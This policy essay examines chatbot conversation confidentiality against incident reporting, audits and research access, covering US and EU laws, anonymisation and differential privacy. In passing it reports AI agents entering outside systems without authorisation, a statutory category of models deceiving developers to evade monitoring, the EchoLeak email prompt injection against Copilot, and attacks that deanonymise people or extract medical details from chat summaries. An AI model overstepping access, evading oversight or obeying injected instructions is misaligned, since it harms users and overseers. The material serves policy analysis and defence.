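But that openness may not last once people know that an answer can lead to an intervention. In a 2025 study, participants repeatedly answered questions about suicidal thoughts while researchers followed procedures for responding to risk. *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment* reports that 48 of the 81 people who answered a question about their own honesty said they had altered what they reported. This is probably the closest available parallel to a chatbot that scans for danger. But the study had no comparison group whose answers nobody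 acted on, so it can't show how many people would have altered their answers anyway.

The best-known study of surveillance and online behaviour looked at what people read rather than what they confided. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, before and after Edward Snowden's June 2013 leaks about American surveillance. Views had been rising before the leaks. They fell at once by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the analysis, and then continued to decline. Page counts can't show who stopped reading or why, and interest in terrorism may have been fading for other reasons. If Penney is right, people changed their behaviour because of news about the surveillance, which had already been going on for years and stayed much the same.

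Researchers studying chatbot users have mostly asked what they find acceptable. Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. About 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT. The researchers also described hypothetical cases in which a company shared chats, varying the recipient, the purpose and the safeguards. Cheon and colleagues note that users' acceptance depended on conditions such as informed consent and de-identification. Acceptance did not detectably differ between hospitals and technology companies as recipients, or between research and advertising as purposes.

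This finding suggests that separate rules for each recipient may not reassure users, who may care more about whether their name is removed than about which body reads the chat. But the survey measured opinions, and the same respondents had typed sensitive things into a service they didn't fully trust. It can't show whether they would type less if an auditor could read a de-identified copy.

### How much people confide now, and what would change it

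Robbins is right that people already confide in services without privilege. He adds that even a marginal gain in candour would not justify courts' loss of evidence. But how much people confide today doesn't show how much they would confide under a different rule.

Suppose 1,000 people have something embarrassing but relevant to tell a chatbot, and 700 of them type it today. A privilege might persuade 200 of the other 300 to type it too, or only ten if most of them are ashamed or have never thought about courts. Robbins's observation fits both cases, so it can't show that the benefit is small. It does put the burden on supporters of a privilege to produce evidence, and so far they have very little.

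A publicised breach could well affect users' candour more than a new privilege would. Users would have to learn about a privilege and believe in it, and most psychologists in the survey couldn't correctly describe a law that governed their own work. An arrest is much easier to understand. In September 2026 a woman in Florida was charged over threats she had typed to Claude, after Anthropic detected them and contacted the authorities. Readers of that story may conclude that Anthropic reports more than it does, particularly since Cheon and colleagues found that no major company publishes the specific facts that lead to a referral.

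Less candour would be good if it meant that a person planning an attack stopped asking a chatbot for help, although the provider would also lose a warning sign. It would be bad for people who have violent or suicidal thoughts but would never act on them, because they would have one fewer place to talk.

### An experiment that would measure candour

Researchers could measure the effect of a rule by randomly varying what people know about it. They would need to ask about a sensitive fact that they could check independently. Drinking would work better than suicidal thoughts, because a blood test can detect alcohol use over the previous few weeks and the experiment would put fewer people at risk.

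Participants would be adults who take methotrexate or another drug that is risky to combine with alcohol. Each would have a blood test, see a notice about confidentiality, and then ask a chatbot for advice about their medicines. The chatbot would ask how much they drink. One group would see a neutral notice, and the other three would each see a prominent notice of a different rule: courts can't obtain the chat, auditors may read a copy without names, or staff will tell the police about serious threats to life. All three rules would apply to everyone and appear in the consent form, so no notice would be false. In the United States, a Certificate of Confidentiality, which protects identifiable research data from most legal demands, could make the promise about courts largely true.

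Researchers would compare the share of recent drinkers in each group who admitted to drinking. If 60% did so after the neutral notice, researchers would need about 1,500 recent drinkers per group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 55%, or about 400 per group to detect a fall to 50%. A fifth group could read a news report about the Florida arrest instead of a notice, to test the effect of publicity.

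Volunteers may trust researchers more than they trust a chatbot company, and in ordinary life few people read notices. A provider could therefore run a second test by showing a prominent notice to randomly chosen accounts and counting how often sensitive subjects came up, without staff reading the chats. It could also compare places where the Florida arrest was big news with places where it wasn't. Some users would switch to another chatbot instead of keeping quiet, so researchers would also have to survey the same people over time about every service they use.

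## What AI incident reports must contain

The main AI incident-reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union don't expressly require a chatbot provider to name or quote a user. The American laws require very little information. A European code of practice calls for details of who was harmed and which inputs led to the harmful answer, so a report that follows it could easily include part of a conversation.

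### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of the most capable AI models. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
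- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a chatbot's dosing errors put 60 patients in hospital over a year, the law would not require a report, because the injuries would come from separate conversations and involve none of these dangers.

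Under the reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police.

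The form doesn't call for a user's words or identity, but nothing in the section forbids a developer from including them. If a developer included a conversation, the public couldn't get the report under California's public records law, but the Office or the state's attorney general could send it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the section doesn't require them to consider users' privacy. It also doesn't restrict how recipients use the report, so an agency could apparently use a user's words against the user unless another law prevented it.

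Members of the public can report incidents too. If the methotrexate patient sent in her log, the Office wouldn't have to review it. The exemption from public records requests covers reports of critical safety incidents, and her overdose isn't one, so her log would have only whatever other protection the records law gives personal information.

From 1 January 2027 the Office must produce an annual summary of "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must also leave out anything that federal or state law prohibits, which may bring in privacy law indirectly. The Act doesn't specify whether anonymising means removing the names of users, developers or both. If only two or three incidents happen in a year, readers may be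 able to guess the developer even if its name is removed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days. It requires a similarly brief account and uses the same definition of an incident, so it would not cover the overdose either.

California's SB 243 comes closer to covering ordinary conversations. It applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. From July 2027, their operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must include the number of times the operator referred users to a crisis service, and its procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide with users. The report may contain nothing else, and the law expressly bars identifiers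 and personal information about users.

That is the clearest protection for users in any of these laws, but the Office will learn little from the reports. The count would be the same whether one teenager saw the crisis message a hundred times or a hundred people each saw it once. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress or that the operator had made its filter more sensitive. The figures also can't show what the chatbot wrote after giving someone the hotline number, which might be the most important fact about a death.

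### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* sets reporting duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 sets separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk. These include the largest models behind consumer chatbots. Their providers must report "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets fixed deadlines for this. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises the code.

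| What happened | Article 73 deadline | Deadline in the Article 55 code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

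Article 73 also sets a two-day deadline for serious incidents that amount to a "widespread infringement", broadly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A provider can meet any of the article's deadlines by filing an incomplete report and adding the rest later. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault.

Article 73 is already in force, but it may not apply to many systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, though not Article 73 itself. Those rules will apply from December 2027 to systems listed by use, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to systems in regulated products. Until the law classifies a system as high-risk, its provider probably doesn't owe a report under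 Article 73. Even after those dates, the Act will generally cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly.

The methotrexate overdose would probably fall outside Article 73 in any case, because a general-purpose chatbot that occasionally answers questions about medicines is unlikely to count as high-risk. A chatbot sold for medical advice might count as a medical device, but for those Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. Injuries fall under the EU's separate medical device rules.

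Article 55 is more promising. Its chapter of the Act has applied since August 2025, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the Act's timetable. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Commission published a reporting template for Article 55 on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

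Under the code, the provider's initial report covers:

- when the incident started and ended;
- the harm, and the victim or affected group;
- the chain of events that led to it;
- the model involved;
- the evidence of the model's involvement;
- what the provider has done or plans to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

The provider must also supply a root cause analysis describing the model's harmful outputs and what contributed to them, including "the inputs used", along with any related pattern it has noticed, such as near misses. It can supply these later, since it sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. As with American medical device reports, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

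Read literally, the code doesn't require a name or a transcript. A provider can identify the victim as "a patient with rheumatoid arthritis" and describe the inputs as a question about the dose of methotrexate. But a provider that fears a fine for leaving something out may attach the whole conversation. The template could prevent this with an instruction to paraphrase inputs unless the exact wording matters.

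Article 55 doesn't clearly cover her overdose. The code sets a fifteen-day deadline for reporting serious harm to health, and nine days of overdosing followed by a hospital stay seems serious enough. But Recital 115, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, discusses these incidents in connection with preventing systemic risks, and a provider could argue that one patient's wrong dose is not that kind of risk. The obligation itself refers simply to serious incidents, so the reading that includes her overdose is somewhat better.

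The provider may need to read her log before it can decide whether to report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts any condition that requires hospital treatment as serious harm. It also includes harm caused indirectly, such as when an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. But it excludes incidents caused by unexpected use or unexpected user errors. The draft doesn't cover Article 55, although a provider applying that article would also have to work out whether its model led to the harm. If the woman mistyped the drug's name, the answer might depend on whether a typing mistake was foreseeable.

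### Confidentiality and data protection in Europe

Article 78 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires regulators to keep the information they receive confidential. It lists interests they must protect, including trade secrets, source code, investigations, national security and legal proceedings. Like SB 53, it doesn't name users' privacy, although its list is not exhaustive. It does help users by allowing authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for their work and requiring them to delete it when they no longer need it.

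Users' main protection comes from other EU law. The Digital Omnibus restates that the rules on personal data, privacy and confidential communications apply to personal data processed under the Act. A provider therefore has to include only the necessary personal details in a report and take particular care with health information. If the report replaced the woman's name with a code, data protection law would probably still apply, because the regulator could require the provider to identify her.

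The rules on keeping records are harder to reconcile with data protection. The code sets a minimum of five years for keeping incident documentation. That is easy to justify for a finding that the chatbot confused a weekly dose with a daily one, but much harder for the passage about her husband. A provider must also warn the authorities before making alterations that could interfere with an investigation under Article 73, and the Commission's draft guidance lists changes to log files among these. Providers that delete chats automatically might therefore have to suspend deletion for the conversations involved.

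The Omnibus also gives new investigative powers to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises chatbots whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Office can inspect such a provider's premises, copy its records and order it to retain any data needed to check compliance. Information it collects with these powers "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation", a restriction that SB 53 lacks. If the Office copied the woman's log during an inspection, it couldn't pass her questions about drinking to her husband's lawyer or a police force investigating her.

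However, the restriction covers only what the Office collects under the article on investigations, and incident reports arrive under other articles. A conversation attached to a report would therefore have only the weaker protection of Article 78 and data protection law. Legislators could close this gap by extending the restriction to incident reports.

### What investigators need to find a cause

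A report can meet every legal requirement and still not explain the error. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts possible causes into three groups and matches each to the evidence that would test it. One group is faults in the system itself, which in the methotrexate case might include bad training data or a recent update. Another is problems in the context, which might include a misspelled drug name or an unreliable web page that the chatbot consulted. The third is "cognitive errors", such as overlooking the word "weekly", though the paper doesn't assume that the model thinks like a person.

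Investigators can look for faults in an AI system by examining its technical documents and records of changes. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that the cause was a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. A user's private conversation might reveal such a problem but would do little to help investigators find its cause.

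The paper treats the user's words as evidence about the context. An investigator who couldn't read them might find a training fault but couldn't rule out a spelling mistake. The model's answers and written reasoning can help test all three kinds of cause. But those answers and reasoning often repeat what the user typed, so removing only the woman's messages wouldn't hide her questions about drinking.

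Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong dose in a conversation that includes a passage about the user's husband. To reproduce the error, investigators need the complete input, the same version of the model and its settings. They could then run the conversation 1,000 times with the passage and 1,000 times without it. If the wrong dose appeared 30 times with the passage and only once without it, the passage would almost certainly be part of the cause. They could then replace it with an invented passage of the same length about a kitchen renovation and run the conversation another 1,000 times. If the error still appeared about 30 times, they could publish the invented version, and only the investigators would need to see the original.

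The paper recommends a similar division. The report would include a redacted log, while the full log, under anonymised identifiers, would be reserved for investigators. Providers would keep all logs for an initial period and extend it if an incident needed further study. The period would also be longer where harm was more likely or could be more severe, for instance when an agent helps someone make financial decisions. That is sensible for bank transfers but would be less welcome in conversations about suicide, because companies would then keep the most sensitive chats longest.

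People who report a problem to OpenAI can include the conversation's ID, which lets the company find the matching log. A regulator's complaint form could ask for the same ID and the user's permission to open that one conversation. The user could then start an investigation without sending the chat to anyone.

Pustozerova and colleagues would record much more, so that investigators can trace attacks on AI agents. Their list includes every message between the user and the agent, all the agent's written reasoning, everything it read or changed, and the credentials it used to access other services. A malicious instruction may exist only briefly while the agent is working, so a provider that starts recording only after signs of trouble could miss it. But a full log of an agent that reads someone's email would contain her correspondents' words as well as her own, and anyone who stole the log could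 use the credentials to get into her accounts. The researchers acknowledge the conflict with data protection and leave it for future research.

The fixed categories that the paper recommends for reports protect patients only if there are few categories. A form with 500 drugs, five kinds of error, eight age bands, 20 regions and 12 months would allow 4.8 million combinations, so if a regulator received 5,000 reports a year, nearly every one would be unique. A form with only 20 classes of drug and the five kinds of error would allow 100 combinations, with an average of 50 reports in each, but it would record methotrexate only by its class. The full set of categories therefore suits a regulator's confidential file much better than a public database.

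### Which incidents depend on a conversation

The kind of incident mostly determines how much confidentiality hinders an investigation. If someone steals a model's weights, investigators need records of who had access, which accounts moved the files and where the data went, but they usually don't need to read customers' chats.

When a developer loses control of a model, the best evidence is the commands the model ran, the permissions it had and the reasoning it wrote down. Pustozerova and colleagues mention recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents got into outside systems without authorisation. If an agent does this during internal testing, there may be no customer whose confidentiality needs protecting. If it is working for a customer, investigators also need the customer's instructions to tell whether the agent exceeded them. Those instructions are more likely to contain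 business secrets than intimate personal details.

When a chatbot harms someone through what it writes, the conversation is usually essential evidence. Hospital records can prove that a woman overdosed, but not whose mistake caused it. Evidence is also most likely to be intimate in these incidents, and the person who confided it is often the victim.

| | Stolen weights | Loss of control | Harm in a conversation |
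|---|---|---|---|
| Need for a user's conversation | Rare | Occasional | Usual |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only if death or injury results | If death or injury results, or if the model's deception materially raises catastrophic risk | Almost never covered |
| SB 243 | Not covered | Not covered | Yearly counts of crisis referrals only |
| Article 55 and its code | Covered as a cybersecurity breach | If it causes a serious incident | Serious harm, though providers could dispute single cases |
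| Article 73 | Only if a high-risk system causes a listed harm | Only if a high-risk system causes a listed harm | Only if the chatbot is high-risk |

In some incidents, the key evidence has only a weak claim to confidentiality. If a chatbot helped someone make a biological weapon that killed 60 people, SB 53 would require a report, and the conversation would be central evidence. The user would be the suspect and would have a much weaker claim to confidentiality than a patient has. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* examines EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. An investigator of such an attack would need the attacker's email, which hardly deserves protection, but could probably manage without reading most of the data it exposed.

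The American laws therefore pose very little risk to users' confidentiality, but mainly because they don't require reports on how conversations injure people. A provider can't convincingly oppose SB 53 or the RAISE Act on the ground that reports would expose its users, because reports about stolen weights or a model that escaped control can nearly always leave users out.

The problem would become serious if California or New York extended its law to injuries like the overdose. Either state could limit the report to the exchange about the dose instead of copying the European code's open-ended request for inputs. It could also restrict how the report is used and add a ban on identifiers like the one in SB 243. Some deaths would still be hard to report this way. If a chatbot spent months encouraging a man to kill himself, no single exchange would explain what happened, and a summary short enough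 to protect his privacy might leave out how the chatbot's answers changed.

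## How auditors and researchers can study conversations

A regulator investigating one overdose can ask the patient for permission to read her chat. But an auditor who wants to know how often chatbots make the same mistake has to examine many conversations, mostly from people who have not complained or been asked for permission.

### Who has access in December 2026

Several outside groups now work inside AI companies, but they mainly study the models. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can make them redact a few kinds of information, including customer data, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним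 дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic therefore seems to expect METR to come across some customer data, but Сизов doesn't say whether METR may read users' chats.

The four groups that OpenAI admitted in November have narrower access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists what its staff will get for six weeks: a few models, their raw written reasoning, some internal tests, safety documents, and many transcripts from training and evaluation runs. The list doesn't mention ChatGPT users' conversations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

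*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of assessors' access, which includes "training and evaluation data" where an assessment needs it. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) found in *Position* that OpenAI trained on consumers' chats unless they opted out. An assessor who reads training data might therefore read users' words, even though nobody intended this.

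Critics have complained more about access to staff than about access to chats. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. For the methotrexate error, the Slack messages could matter as much as the chats, because they might show whether anyone at the company had noticed it.

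Commercial secrecy has already limited what outsiders can publish. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A UK parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf to supply the missing material, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Her letter gives only commercial reasons, so a law protecting users' confidentiality would not have affected the dispute.

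On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House's AI task force to hire auditors by the end of the month. The agreement is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026) and carries no penalties (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). Faisal describes the auditors' job as monitoring the safety of models, which might or might not include reading what those models tell people. The companies also set January dates for control standards (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026), and those standards could settle whether it does.

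None of these descriptions clearly permits or expressly forbids outsiders to read ordinary users' conversations. An auditor could approve a company's models without learning what responses patients had received.

### Legal routes for researchers

All of these outsiders depend on a company's cooperation. A law could let researchers in without it.

Canada's *Bill C-34*, introduced in the House of Commons in June 2026, would create a Digital Safety Commission with power over social media and chatbots. Its data provisions cover accrediting people, ordering access to electronic data, handling complaints, and publication. An earlier bill, C-63, which lapsed in 2025, followed a similar sequence. Under C-63, each company would have listed its data sets in a safety plan, and an accredited researcher could have read the list and asked the regulator to order access for a particular project. Such a list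 would be valuable in itself, because outsiders usually can't ask for records they don't know exist.

C-34 covers chatbots that people could use to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, including one that resembles therapeutic support. Most general-purpose chatbots can be used this way, so the bill would probably cover the one that gave the wrong dose. But the bill's opening definitions don't define "electronic data". If the term covers only statistics about chats, a researcher could count dosing questions but couldn't check the chatbot's answers.

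The European Union already has a scheme of this kind, in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. A researcher applies to a national regulator and has to show that they are independent of commercial interests, have a plan to keep the data secure, and need that particular data. If the regulator approves, the company has 15 days to ask for a change, on the grounds that it doesn't hold the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. A company that asks for a change must suggest an alternative. The researcher has to publish the results free of charge.

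The research must concern risks to society as a whole, which under the Act include risks to public health, so widespread dosing errors should qualify. It is less clear whether the Act covers the chatbot. Article 40 applies only to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A "platform" in this sense spreads users' content to the public, which a private chat does not do.

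Search is a more promising route. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, and the Commission began assessing whether to designate it. But a designation that covered only search might not cover the woman's question if ChatGPT had answered without looking up the dose online. Researchers have a better argument for chatbots built into designated platforms, such as Grok on X, because the chatbot is part of a service the Act already covers.

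In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) ask companies to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts for it. These promises would help outside testers, whose work a company might otherwise mistake for abuse. Their testing raises no confidentiality problem because they write the questions themselves.

### The twenty million ChatGPT logs

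The copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI is the best available test of how a court balances these interests. It involved a sample of twenty million conversations, a number OpenAI had proposed. The sample consisted of random consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business customers. The parties later disagreed about whether the publishers should get the whole sample or only the conversations that OpenAI's searches found.

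OpenAI objected that nearly all the users had nothing to do with the case. It also pointed out that each log was a complete conversation, whereas a California court in an earlier case against Anthropic had dealt with separate question-and-answer pairs, which reveal much less. OpenAI compared the difference to overhearing a whole conversation instead of a five-second fragment.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the full sample in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. She relied on three safeguards: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order would restrict who saw it. She also found that even logs containing no news articles were relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January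 2026. He held that she had properly weighed users' privacy and didn't have to choose the least intrusive way to get the evidence.

The case supports auditors on one point. The court didn't make the publishers rely on searches run by OpenAI, the company they were suing, and an auditor has the same reason to want a sample that the audited company didn't select. The publishers later accused OpenAI of concealing its search tools, which makes this caution look sensible whether or not the accusation proves true.

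The case is also a poor model because, by the publishers' estimate, very few of the conversations bore specifically on their claims. The order therefore exposed a huge number of people unconnected to the dispute for each useful log. The protective order restrains the lawyers and experts who receive the logs, but it wouldn't restrain a thief, and if a copy leaked, only the de-identification would still protect users.

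### Can a conversation be made anonymous?

Software can find and delete most names, email addresses and phone numbers, but a few ordinary facts can still identify someone. Suppose a reader can tell from the methotrexate log that the user is a 58-year-old woman in a town of 20,000 people. The town might have 130 women of that age, and perhaps two or three of them have rheumatoid arthritis. The passage about leaving her husband would probably be enough to identify her. Deleting the town's name would help a lot, but a mention of a local bus route or the weather on the day of a flood could still reveal it.

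People could always do this detective work, but it took too long to be worth doing to thousands of strangers until language models made it fast. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave models people's Reddit comments and asked for facts such as where the writer lived and how much they earned. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen et al., 2026) describes a system that identifies people rather than just guessing facts about them. It extracts clues from someone's anonymous writing, searches for profiles that fit, and then has a model compare the best candidates. In one test, the system matched up to 68% of users to the right profile, with 90% of its matches correct, while older methods matched almost nobody.

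The evidence closest to chat logs comes from *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026), by Tianshi Li, who also co-wrote *Position*. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews that an AI had conducted with professionals, after removing identifying details. Li took 24 interviews in which scientists discussed their work, and used widely available models with web search to link six of the interviews to particular publications. The test was small, and the scientists were easy to identify because they publish papers about the work they described. The woman with arthritis may have written nothing public, but her husband already knows most of the clues and wouldn't need the internet to identify her.

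Researchers have given little attention to the danger that personal facts can be inferred from harmless-looking text. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences and found that 92% dealt with models memorising their training data or with cryptographic protection of chats. The remaining 8% covered inference and two other problems.

De-identification is still worth doing because it prevents casual recognition and makes a leak less damaging. But the evidence of its limits is strong enough that nobody should rely on it alone to publish a large set of real chats, or treat the text as anonymous when deciding who may read it. Anyone who receives the chats must be banned from identifying people in them and given a secure place to work.

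In a secure room, researchers work on a computer that someone else controls. They can't copy anything from it, and staff check each table before it leaves. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and Harvard researchers, used a version of this to compare users' jobs with their chats. It matched the two in a protected system that gave results only for groups of at least 100 people. A similar system could match chatbot users' questions about drug doses to hospital records, but with the same minimum it would hide any error that had injured fewer than 100 people.

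### Summaries instead of transcripts

Another approach is to have software read the conversations and let people see only a summary. Anthropic described an early system of this kind in *Clio* (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024). Clio worked in stages:

1. A model summarised each conversation, under instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software grouped similar summaries together.
3. It discarded groups that came from too few people or conversations.
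4. A model gave each remaining group a title and a description.
5. Another check removed descriptions that still seemed to identify someone.

An analyst might then see "questions about the dose of arthritis drugs" and the size of the group, without any patient's words. In a test on about 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. That is accurate enough to show what people use a chatbot for, but the test doesn't establish that Clio could distinguish a right dose from a wrong one, which is much harder.

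Anthropic has let outsiders design studies for its tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups chose what to investigate, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analyzed the aggregate results themselves. The groups could therefore pursue questions that the company might not have picked, but they had to rely on its word that the tool had processed the right conversations and counted correctly.

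An auditor could check some of this by planting 200 invented conversations with dosing errors and seeing how many the tool counted. If it counted 150, she would know that it misses about a quarter of such errors. If the tool ran in a trusted execution environment, she could also confirm that the company had used the agreed version.

Summaries can also leak private details. In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a system built like Clio by adding fake chats that resembled a target's. The system grouped the fakes with the real chat, which got the group past the minimum size, and then included some of the target's details in the group's summary. Knowing only the target's basic demographics and one symptom, the attackers recovered the rest of the medical history in 39% of cases. The target chats were invented, and an outsider would need access to the summaries to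 try this on a real company. False incident reports could defeat a minimum group size in much the same way. The attack shows why some researchers want a mathematical guarantee of privacy instead of a series of filters.

### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy is such a guarantee. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). It adds random noise to a statistic so that nobody can tell from the result whether any particular person was in the data.

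Take two data sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes the woman's records and the other doesn't. M is the procedure that turns a data set into a published result, and S is any set of results it might produce. M is differentially private if, for every such pair, whichever of the two comes first,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so including her records can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Someone who sees the figure learns almost nothing about whether she is in it, even if they know everything about everyone else. If ε is 1, her records could make a result up to 2.7 times as likely, so the protection is much weaker.

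The usual method for a simple count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes larger errors less likely. If each person can change the count by at most one, the chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−εt). About 95% of the time, the noise stays within 30 when ε is 0.1 and within 3 when ε is 1.

Suppose a regulator publishes how many people each chatbot error affected last year.

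| People affected | Likely published figure, ε = 0.1 | Likely published figure, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,970 to 10,030 | 9,997 to 10,003 |
| 60 | 30 to 90 | 57 to 63 |
| 2 | −28 to 32 | −1 to 5 |

At the stricter setting, the noise changes the count of 10,000 by at most 0.3% in most years, which is too little to matter, but it hides the count of two. If the regulator investigated any error with a published figure above 30, an error that hurt nobody would trigger an investigation 2.5% of the time, one that hurt two people 3% of the time, and one that hurt 60 people 97.5% of the time.

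A figure that reliably distinguished two victims from none would reveal a good deal about each of them, so better engineering couldn't remove this problem. The regulator can get a more reliable figure only by choosing a larger ε and accepting weaker protection.

Chat logs make the trade-off worse in two ways. One patient may ask about her dose twenty times. If the regulator counted conversations instead of people, it would need twenty times as much noise to hide her, and even the count of 10,000 could be off by 600. The protection also weakens as the regulator publishes more. If it released a count every month with ε at 0.1, someone who appeared in all twelve would have a total ε of 1.2 for the year. Counting each person once solves the first problem, but the second limits how many questions researchers can ask of the same logs.

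Differential privacy can produce descriptions as well as counts. *Urania* (Liu et al., 2025) applies it to a system similar to Clio. Noise is added when grouping the conversations and choosing keywords for each group, and a model then writes the description from the keywords alone. The attack with fake chats should reveal very little against such a system, because no single chat can influence the keywords much. But a rare danger would hardly ever appear in enough conversations to produce a keyword.

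Companies already report figures small enough for this to matter. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week and puts requests that broke its election rules at about 0.002%. If that share applies to the whole sample, it is five conversations. Noise at the stricter setting would obscure a count that small. Even without noise, a count of five in a random sample is compatible with a true rate from a third of the reported rate to more than twice as high.

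### Finding the rare harms

Someone therefore has to read some conversations to find rare harms, but the number should be as small as possible. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous dosing error. An auditor choosing conversations at random would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Almost all of the users involved would lose some privacy even though their conversations contained no such error.

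Suppose that one conversation in 500 asks about a dose and that software can pick these out. One in 20 of them would contain the error, so the auditor would need to read only about 60 for the same 95% chance of finding it. She could read them in a secure room, with names removed, and take out only a note of the drug and the mistake. That would be enough for a public warning about methotrexate, without any statistics about patients. She should also read a small random sample of the conversations the software rejected, or she would be trusting the company's filter again.

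This is much better than disclosing either twenty million logs or none, and most people who oppose a general right for auditors to read chats should find it acceptable. Its weakness, as with other automated checks, is that somebody has to know what to look for.

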